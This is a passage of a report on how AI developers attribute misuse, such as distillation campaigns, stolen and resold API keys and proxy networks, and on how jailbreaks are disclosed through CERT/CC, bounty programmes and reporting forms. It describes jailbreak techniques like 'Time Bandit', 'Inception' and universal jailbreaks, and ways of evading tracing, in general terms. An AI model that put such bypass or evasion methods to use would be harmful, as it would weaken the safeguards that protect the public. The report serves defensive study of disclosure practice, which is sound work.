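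Each kind of evidence can mislead on its own. Two users may share a network address because they use the same VPN, or a prompt because both copied it, and a user may lie about their employer. An attribution becomes convincing when several independent clues agree. For example, Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly separate news websites because they shared a hosting setup, their owner had registered the domains within a ten-week period, and they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. It traced them to a French advertising agency.

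Anthropic could not confirm which clients had paid the agency, so even a strong attribution to an operator can leave the sponsor unknown. In a hacking group it calls GTG-10007, Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in China's Hunan province, and knew that one had been interviewing for a job at a security company. It described their work as espionage but did not call the group state-sponsored. It did call GTG-1002 state-sponsored, though it had published far less about the people behind that group.

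OpenAI was similarly cautious when it found that an X account had posted images previously shared by accounts from an earlier Chinese influence operation. It thought the overlap made a link between the two operations more plausible but did not establish one conclusively.

### Copied prompts and resold access

Once a technique circulates, finding it in a log reveals little about who typed it. A campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026 shows this problem at scale. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

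OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of the 15,000 to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest of the activity was related (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). That caution was sensible because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so Moonshot was not alone in knowing about it.

The same difficulty affects whole methods of attack. Two groups that Anthropic describes as unconnected, a Russian-speaking extortionist and a French-speaking political activist, both used publicly available software for running AI-driven attacks. The similarity shows only that both could download the same software. Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because one person with an AI agent can now do work that used to need a team.

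The account, the other obvious clue, is less reliable when access is stolen or resold. When an attacker uses a stolen API key (the code that lets a customer's software call the model), the activity appears under the customer's account in the developer's records. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, rotating them so that the malicious requests mixed with the key owners' normal traffic.

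Resellers make tracing harder still. Many people in countries where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models buy access through proxy services, known in China as "transfer stations". In February 2026, Anthropic described how such services spread traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts. An account may therefore carry requests from many people, and each person's requests may be split among many accounts. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warned in a joint advisory that these services make activity harder to trace, and that some aggregators (companies offering many models through one service) automatically obscure information about their users.

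Criminals also resell access under another name. Xanthorox was advertised as a private AI for writing malware and phishing messages but ran on commercial and open-source AI products, according to the news site Security Affairs' summary of a February 2026 Google report. A developer that found malicious requests from such a tool might identify its seller but learn nothing about the buyer.

In the most complicated case, the person making the request did not know which model was answering. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Someone tracing one of those requests would find a fake account, then a proxy service, then Moonshot, and finally a customer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. If that customer had asked for something forbidden, it would have been wrong to conclude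 that they meant to misuse Claude.

Banning accounts one at a time does little against these networks. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all together. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a blocked country. That makes fake accounts harder to open, but criminals are working on ways around the checks. Anthropic found the extortionist's group intercepting victims' genuine identity checks on other services and taking over the verified sessions.

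### Keeping logs long enough to investigate

Nobody can trace a request after the developer has deleted its record. This is the main argument for Anthropic's requirement to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The known cases suggest that 30 days is useful but leaves little margin. The campaign against OpenAI lasted about four weeks from the first observed activity to the final disruption. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist's campaign lasted a month. An investigator who noticed such a campaign only near its end would have a few days before the earliest logs began to expire, unless someone had already preserved them.

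Everyone whose conversations Anthropic keeps loses some privacy, though almost none of them have done anything wrong and some have never dealt with Anthropic. The requests that Moonshot forwarded included surveillance footage of one person and working passwords or keys belonging to several large Chinese companies. Anthropic thought the user who uploaded the footage was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Xiaomi also replayed its users' conversations through Claude, with the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Anthropic could describe all this because its staff or systems had examined the content. Shorter retention would have protected these people better, but it would also have made it harder to discover what Moonshot and Xiaomi were doing.

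Anthropic has not yet published evidence that the Fable 5 retention requirement has helped catch anyone. Its September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in it involved Fable or Mythos models. This could be because Fable 5 had been available only since June, or because its stronger safeguards may have sent attackers elsewhere. Anthropic saw staff at the Chinese company Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's hacking abilities and switch to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. These explanations could account for the absence of cases, but they don't show that the retention requirement works, though it is reasonable to expect that it does.

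Under the alternative that Anthropic announced that month, business customers store the logs themselves. This reduces the loss of privacy but probably makes tracing harder. An attacker who rotates keys stolen from ten companies would leave a small part of the evidence with each, and by default no one at Anthropic would read the parts together.

### What outsiders can check

Companies that publish threat reports ask readers to trust conclusions drawn from private logs. Johnson, writing for the security news site CyberScoop, noted that OpenAI had given no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI replied that it was not sharing more "for security reasons". After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions.

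China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar objection on 9 September, when it rejected the US agencies' distillation allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry has a stake in the dispute, as do Anthropic and OpenAI, which are accusing their competitors.

The X user's complaint would have been a fairer criticism of the GTG-1002 report, which included no network addresses, domain names or other technical indicators. A company that feared it had been a target had nothing to search for in its own records. In September 2026 Anthropic listed attackers' addresses and domains for several cases, along with archived copies of propaganda. It also cited a July Microsoft report on a method one of the groups had used to steal data and deliver malware. Outsiders can check that a fake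 news site exists or search their own systems for an attacker's address, but they still can't check the link between that site or address and a Claude account.

Companies have a good reason to withhold some of this evidence. If a company explains that it connected 29 accounts through the layout of their prompts, the operator will change the layout. This is presumably what OpenAI meant by "security reasons", though it did not elaborate. A company can still show the evidence privately to others who can test it, though this helps other developers more than the public. OpenAI says it shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

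Microsoft subjected its allegations about Storm-2139 to a stricter test by taking them to court. It kept the prompts and images out of its filings to avoid spreading them, but the people it named can contest the allegations before a judge if they appear.

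## Jailbreaks filed as software vulnerabilities at CERT/CC

A developer that traces misuse can remove the attackers from its own service, but if their jailbreak also works on other companies' chatbots, somebody has to tell those companies. For software flaws, this is often the job of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In January and April 2025, CERT/CC published notices about jailbreaks in the format it uses for faulty software. These notices are a small practical test of how well the rules for handling software flaws fit jailbreaks.

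### How software disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the vendor reproduces the flaw a finder reported, works out which versions contain it and writes a patch. The vendor or a coordinator assigns a CVE identifier, a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Once the details are public, customers check whether they run an affected version.

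A software vulnerability record can list exactly which versions are affected. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code, had a flaw in how it handled text passed to a language model. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, plus two later ranges with equally precise limits. An administrator could use this list to check quickly whether their version is affected.

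A finder can ask CERT/CC for help, for instance when a vendor doesn't answer or many vendors have the same problem. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then contact the vendor. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is to publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to an established standard. It considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation, but sets a deadline because, in its experience, people who find a flaw and see no prospect of responsible publication often publish it themselves to force the vendor to act.

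Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Its FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025) explains that its researchers had previously let vendors decide when to publish for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. With the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time.

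These periods are getting shorter. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch, then usually waited another 30 for people to install it. On 13 November 2026, the team dropped the extra period and began publishing on day 90 regardless. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) attributes the change to language models, which let attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. These deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, not to jailbreaks of Claude that others report to Anthropic.

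### The 2025 notices

David Kuszmar found the "Time Bandit" jailbreak in November 2024. It confused ChatGPT about the historical period of a conversation and could get it to give instructions for making weapons or drugs. According to SC Media, he tried to reach OpenAI directly without success. heise online adds that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that handles flaw reports for many firms. Both accounts rely on reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. Kuszmar then took the jailbreak to CERT/CC.

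CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days later. Its analysts had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. They also noticed that ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway.

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the flaw, and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working on robustness. Neither CERT/CC nor the spokesperson explained what had changed. The vendor table in the same notice lists OpenAI's status as unknown and says that CERT/CC has received no statement from the company. The quotation presumably reached CERT/CC by some route other than the vendor form.

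CERT/CC's April notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covered more companies. Kuszmar had reported a second jailbreak, "Inception", which relied on fictional scenarios, and Jacob Liddle had reported one that got the model to discuss how it should not reply. Almost identical wording worked on multiple services. The notice lists eight companies' chatbots as vulnerable to Inception, and all of those except Meta's as vulnerable to Liddle's technique. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks low severity on their own, but thought the shared weakness increased the risk.

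| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication on 25 April | Response in the vendor table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No statement; status unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March; "Not Affected" by Inception, unknown for the other |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No statement; status unknown |
| X | 8 April | 17 | No statement; status unknown |
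| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry, although the text names Copilot |

CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services. The table contains one statement, from DeepSeek, which describes no specific change. The other companies may have fixed the problem quietly or replied in a way the table does not show, but readers cannot tell which, if any, did.

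DeepSeek replied that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked. It therefore considered this "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek accepted that somebody had bypassed its safety restrictions but disputed how the bypass was classified. The table still lists DeepSeek as not affected, although the text above names it as affected.

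The version for automated tools is even less useful. CERT/CC warns in that file that its notices mainly identify vendors, not specific products. The only product entry is "DeepSeek Products", listed as known not to be affected, so a program that scanned the file for vulnerable products would find none. A second machine-readable copy, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, lists no CVE identifiers and gives no severity score.

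CERT/CC contacted seven companies about the same problem, which few individual finders could do. But X had only 17 days' notice before publication, while five others had 50, and the public learned little about what each company had fixed.

### Report forms designed for AI

A week after CERT/CC sent the first of those notifications, Longpre and Appel presented a standard report form, designed with 32 co-authors, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). It has fields for the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates, along with tags that help the recipient prioritise reports. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend measuring how often the bad output appears. They wanted a new coordination centre to receive these reports, pass them to everyone affected and set embargoes for sensitive flaws.

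FLARE-AI, an open-source website released as a demo on 1 July 2026, puts much of this into practice. Anyone can use it to describe an AI flaw once and send the report to several organisations. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CERT/CC.

The researchers found that the existing forms are inconsistent. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields and MITRE's has 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to set priorities. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly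 have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be a crime even as evidence, so the site does not accept those reports and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions follow. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the system named, but the finder chooses who receives it. By default the site stores nothing, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

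Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to CERT/CC through a process that Carnegie Mellon University describes in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's case management platform. Staff at CERT/CC and on the university's AI security response team review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the companies concerned. They can issue CVE identifiers and public notices like those of 2025.

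In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, so a single form would save a lot of work. When their form launched, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Researchers tested early versions by filing flaws they had already found, which helped improve the questions but could not show whether developers would act on the reports.

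Wider distribution also carries risks. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Sending a dangerous jailbreak to twelve recipients would create at least the risk of a leak, and a leaked jailbreak may be easier to use than a leaked software flaw.

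### Reproducing a jailbreak

Many software flaws behave the same way every time, so the vendor can reproduce them by following the finder's steps. But a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, because most services choose each word partly at random. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in five, a developer who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and might wrongly close the report.

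Longpre and Appel deal with this well by asking how often a jailbreak works, rather than whether it works. Checking a fix also takes repeated attempts. If a jailbreak fails 20 times in a row, it could still succeed on up to 14% of attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and running that many attempts is easy to automate but impractical by hand.

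A frequency is only meaningful if the tester judges each answer correctly. In DeepSeek's case, the model produced parameters that looked like secret information, but the company said they were hallucinated. A chatbot can invent a recipe for a weapon just as easily. Reproducing a jailbreak therefore involves checking both that the model answers and that the answer is what it appears to be, which may take an expert when the subject is biology or chemistry.

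### Identifying the affected version

In January, CERT/CC named a specific model, ChatGPT-4o. In April it listed only services, such as Claude and Gemini, each of which offered more than one model. It could not give a version range like GitLab's "16.0 up to 17.6.5", because customers of a hosted model never receive a numbered copy. The developer can change the model, its standing instructions or its classifiers overnight without telling anyone, as OpenAI apparently did in November 2023.

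A report needs more than the model's name, even when the model hasn't changed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the finder's location (because local laws differ) and how the finder reached the model. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products. Most of the forms in the survey have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to a free-text box, if they collect them at all.

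A timestamp is the best available substitute for a version number, because the developer presumably knows what it was running at a given time, even if the finder does not. It is less useful to the public. A customer who reads in June that a jailbreak worked in March can only find out whether it still works by trying it.

Silvanovich says it has always been hard to decide whether a flaw is fixed in hosted software, which vendors do not ship to users, and that her team often exchanged several messages with a vendor over a single case. Project Zero therefore stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw was fixed. Publishing jailbreaks on a set date would avoid the same argument, but some would still work when published.

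### One flaw or a sample of many

A CVE identifier refers to a particular defect. A separate catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that cause such defects. GitLab's flaw has a CVE number and belongs to a CWE class for software that fails to neutralise text before putting it into a model's prompt. If another company made the same mistake in its own code, its flaw would get a new CVE number but belong to the same CWE class.

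Jailbreaks are harder to separate into distinct flaws than ordinary software bugs are. If each wording counted as a flaw, the list would fill up with near copies, as the forums did in 2023. CERT/CC sensibly filed techniques instead, giving Inception and Liddle's method one entry each. But Inception is a form of role-play, which people had been using against ChatGPT for more than two years. Whether it is a new flaw or another example of an old one depends on how broadly the flaw is described, and so does when a company has finished fixing it.

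The CVE programme has not settled when AI-related flaws should receive identifiers. CVE Board minutes from before a 2025 conference record that a working group was still trying to clarify this. In other minutes, the Board discussed the group's draft playbook, which covers prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, the chip maker, similarly reasons that a model is behaving as expected when an attack extracts its training data, so the surrounding system has to provide the protection.

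On this view, the GitLab flaw clearly deserves a CVE identifier, because GitLab's own code was at fault. The case is weaker for a jailbreak typed straight into a chatbot. A missing classifier could count as a fault in the surrounding system, but then almost any harmful answer would qualify. The playbook was a draft awaiting the Board's comments, so it isn't a ruling against jailbreaks. CERT/CC says it intends every eligible flaw it coordinates to receive a CVE identifier, but it assigned none in April 2025 and did not say why.

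### What a patch can do

Programmers usually patch a software flaw by changing the lines that caused it. Project Zero has seen patches that were incomplete or introduced another flaw, but there is normally a mistake to find, and a correct patch removes it. A developer who trains a classifier to recognise the Inception jailbreak makes it harder to use, but doesn't remove whatever lets fiction override the model's training.

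Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The newsletter compares jailbreaks with SQL injection, an attack in which hostile text reaches a database as a command. Programmers have made SQL injection much rarer but have not eliminated it. Separating instructions from ordinary content is harder with chatbots, because both are in plain language.

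The proof supports pessimism less than it seems to, because it shows that a successful prompt exists but not how long it would take to find. Software vendors patch the flaws they know about, even though nobody expects them to remove every flaw from a large program.

In one respect, hosted models are easier to fix than ordinary software. Willis (2025) points out that a software flaw is fixed for a user only when that user installs the update, and that a patch may first have to pass from a component's maker to the companies that use the component in their products. When OpenAI changes a classifier on its own servers, the change immediately applies to everyone who uses the service through that classifier. Attackers also have no patch file to reverse-engineer. A developer could therefore often meet a deadline much shorter than 90 days, at least for blocking the reported technique, although how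 fast developers actually do this would have to be measured.

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published the weights of some of their models. A developer can publish a safer version of such a model but cannot recall the copies people already have. Ordinary software has a similar problem with customers who never update, but those customers mostly endanger themselves, so they have a reason to install the patch. With a downloaded model, the person who would have to install the safer version may be the one who wants the dangerous answers. It is worth notifying a company that hosts an open model for others, because the company can update the model or add a classifier, but disclosure comes too late to help with private copies.

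### Who benefits from being told

Readers of a software vulnerability notice can install the patch, or turn off the affected feature until there is one. A jailbreak usually endangers people other than the chatbot's user, and a potential victim of malware written by a jailbroken model can't protect themselves by learning that nested fiction can jailbreak Gemini. Businesses that build products on a model can take some precautions. The bookshop from earlier could check its chatbot's replies for the murderer's name, whether or not the model's developer fixed the jailbreak.

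Publishing an unfixed jailbreak may also do more harm than publishing an unfixed software flaw. Google Project Zero has argued that its own disclosures barely help attackers, because each report typically covers only one part of an attack and turning it into something usable takes much skill. But a universal jailbreak may be a block of text that anyone can paste. CERT/CC avoided this problem by describing the techniques in general terms and leaving out the prompts.

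The pressure that a deadline puts on the vendor is the part of software vulnerability disclosure that carries over best to jailbreaks. Kuszmar could not get through to OpenAI by himself, but within 45 days of CERT/CC's notification, a public notice reported that the company had acted. This is only one case, and OpenAI may already have been working on the problem, but it fits Project Zero's longer experience with vendors who had no deadline.

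The argument for short embargoes also applies to jailbreaks. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users for less time. Jailbreaks are probably at least as easy to rediscover, since many need imagination more than technical skill and anyone with an account can find one.

### Google's objection and the reply

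Google has gone furthest in treating jailbreaks as a different kind of problem from software vulnerabilities. Google (2023) did not reward reports of harmful answers that were already available online, which is roughly a test of uplift. In October 2025 it introduced a separate reward programme for AI flaws that excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek noted that Google still encouraged people to report jailbreaks, but that it said a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs people to the feedback tools in its products.

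This argument has some merit. Reward programmes pay for each jailbreak found, so if the supply is inexhaustible, a company could pay for thousands without getting much closer to a safe model. Retraining a model so that fiction no longer overrides its rules is a research project, and a finder can't reasonably demand that it be finished within 45 days.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that fixes need not take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS and has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They also tried Google's feedback tools. The thumbs-down button lets a user label an answer as unsafe, but the user gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints warns that Google may take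 no action. Neither has a place to describe the technique, which a developer would need to know to block more than that one answer.

Their second point is stronger than their first. Even if Google is right that a complete fix will take years, it still needs to know which techniques work today, and its tools do not collect that information. Objections to paying for jailbreak reports also don't rule out accepting them, since CERT/CC accepts reports without paying for them.

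Software disclosure practice already allows extra time for problems that need long-term work. CERT/CC extends its deadline when a repair requires changes to a standard, and Google's Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. When a vendor declines to fix something, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes it. If finders applied that rule to every jailbreak that a company considered out of scope, they would publish working prompts for dangerous material. The rule would not strictly apply to Google, because Google doesn't say it will ignore jailbreaks, but a finder who gets no reply may see little difference.

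Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the finder publish once the embargo ended. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models. Simultaneous notice would have spared X its 17 days in April 2025. Getting companies to answer is harder, because CERT/CC had no power to compel them and a voluntary clearinghouse would have none either.

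## Reporting one jailbreak to several companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to find out whether each company accepts such reports and on what terms. Rich Barton-Cooper, the MATS researcher who tried Google's feedback tools, had to do this after he came across a universal jailbreak on 9 September 2025 while working on another project. It took him two or three hours to get it working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time.

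In October he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) through the company's email address for problems with its models. He included screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated response. They don't specify which jailbreak it was, but it was almost certainly the one from September. He had begun reporting that one to developers the same month and tested it on xAI's Grok 4 throughout the autumn.

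He says some developers have since fixed the weakness and others have kept releasing models with it. He later tried the jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The newest Anthropic models in the test never fully complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully complied with about a third of the requests when he set its reasoning to the minimum.

Grok 4.5 gave one incomplete harmful answer, but FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke the same model with other techniques. SpaceXAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's email without telling him, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. A finder who gets no reply can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem, so they don't know when it is safe to publish.

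Having contacts helps only up to a point. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper say companies listen to it. But the companies dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

### Where each company accepts reports

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Those programmes are for ordinary security problems, such as a way to read other users' data. For jailbreaks, Google points people to its feedback tools, and SpaceXAI points them to the email address that Barton-Cooper used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no alternative at Meta.

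OpenAI and Anthropic have recently started paying for some jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

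Three programmes now matter most to someone with a dangerous jailbreak. In each of them, the company that receives the report also judges it.

| Programme | Terms as of | What it covers | Who can take part | Pay | May the finder tell rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | May 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
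| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000, or less for partial success | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber | August 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes |

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information secret. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed, without Anthropic's express consent.

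They also have to sign before they can find out whether their jailbreak qualifies. Anthropic tests each submission against a set of biology questions that it shows only to accepted participants, and it pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. It does not share the grading rubric, and it decides at its "sole criteria and discretion". A finder who thinks the grade is too low cannot appeal to an independent body and must still stay silent.

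OpenAI's rules have been similar. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, entrants had to find a single prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system. The NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The $25,000 reward was for the first person to succeed, so the second might have received a partial award or nothing while still being bound by the NDA. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6.

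If Barton-Cooper's jailbreak had qualified for the full amount in both biology programmes, he could have earned $85,000. But if he had signed with Anthropic first, he would have needed its consent to submit the jailbreak to OpenAI or to warn Google, which pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe telling a second company as legally ambiguous under these agreements. A finder could avoid most of the problem by informing every other company before signing anything, but only if those companies have a way to receive the report.

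Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers, which is too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and people outside the bounty could use it. In May, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its paid security bounty but gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic didn't offer payment through either route, and the form didn't strictly cover chemical-weapons jailbreaks. But a universal jailbreak good enough to worry about would probably work on biology too, so its finder did have a way to report it to Anthropic.

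OpenAI's public alternative is less useful for this purpose. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Like Google, which objects to paying for jailbreaks, OpenAI prefers to pay for problems that it can fix one at a time.

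### Why Anthropic treats biology and cyber differently

Anthropic opened its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back after the suspension, and published a draft severity scale at the same time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channel's terms approvingly. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. The finder can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report it to other companies in the meantime.

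They think the contrast with the biology programme comes more from outside pressure than from any difference in danger. The US government had intervened over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks credibly, and nothing comparable had happened in biology. The timing fits this explanation. There is also a reasonable safety argument for treating the two fields differently. If a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's owner can repair it, but nobody can repair a pathogen. Software security researchers are also used to coordinated disclosure, so Anthropic could borrow rules that its cyber researchers already knew.

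These considerations justify keeping the prompts and answers secret in biology, but they less clearly justify stopping a researcher from saying that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it.

The biology terms also conflict with what Anthropic asks of people who find other kinds of flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells researchers who find a weakness in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. In its security bounty, the company promises that it will "never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to others. A person who finds a way to break into accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore warn both, while a member of the biology programme needs permission to do so.

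The secrecy may be partly left over from earlier bounties. Anthropic's 2024 programme tested unreleased safeguards, and so did the 2025 programme described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Companies commonly ask testers of unreleased products to keep quiet, and outsiders lose little by not hearing about a weakness that never reached them. But the current programme tests the model and classifiers that the public is using.

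### What the bounties have found

The clearest published result concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the Anthropic defence that the company's biology bounty targets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the defence, about two years of full-time work for one person, and found only one fully successful attack. The institute's researchers later got through with an automated method, so the result is good evidence that the defence was hard to beat by hand, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

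It also suggests that the prizes are small for the work involved. At one success per 3,700 hours, a $35,000 reward comes to less than $10 per hour of effort. But skill varies widely. The UK institute broke GPT-5.5 within six hours, though not necessarily under the bounty's rules, and a team that fast would find $25,000 attractive. Someone less sure of winning might do better looking for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical security flaw, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

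OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It started a similar round for GPT-5 that September and one for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July, it did not announce whether anyone had won an earlier round, and participants could not say because they had signed NDAs. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted stronger entrants, or because people had won and it wanted more of them.

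Anthropic contributed jailbreaks from its bounty to the set of 28 in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which shows that a company can use confidential reports in public research without revealing the prompts. The bounty's terms let Anthropic use, share or publish anything a participant submits, indefinitely, but the participant needs permission to discuss the same material.

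The two companies whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks pay for jailbreaks, and the two whose models broke exclude them from their programmes, but this doesn't show that paying for jailbreaks makes models safer. A company that cares about misuse will probably spend money on both bounties and classifiers, and the classifiers alone could explain the difference. Meta also excludes jailbreaks, yet its Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 of Barton-Cooper's requests when its reasoning was on.

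### How long a jailbreak should stay secret

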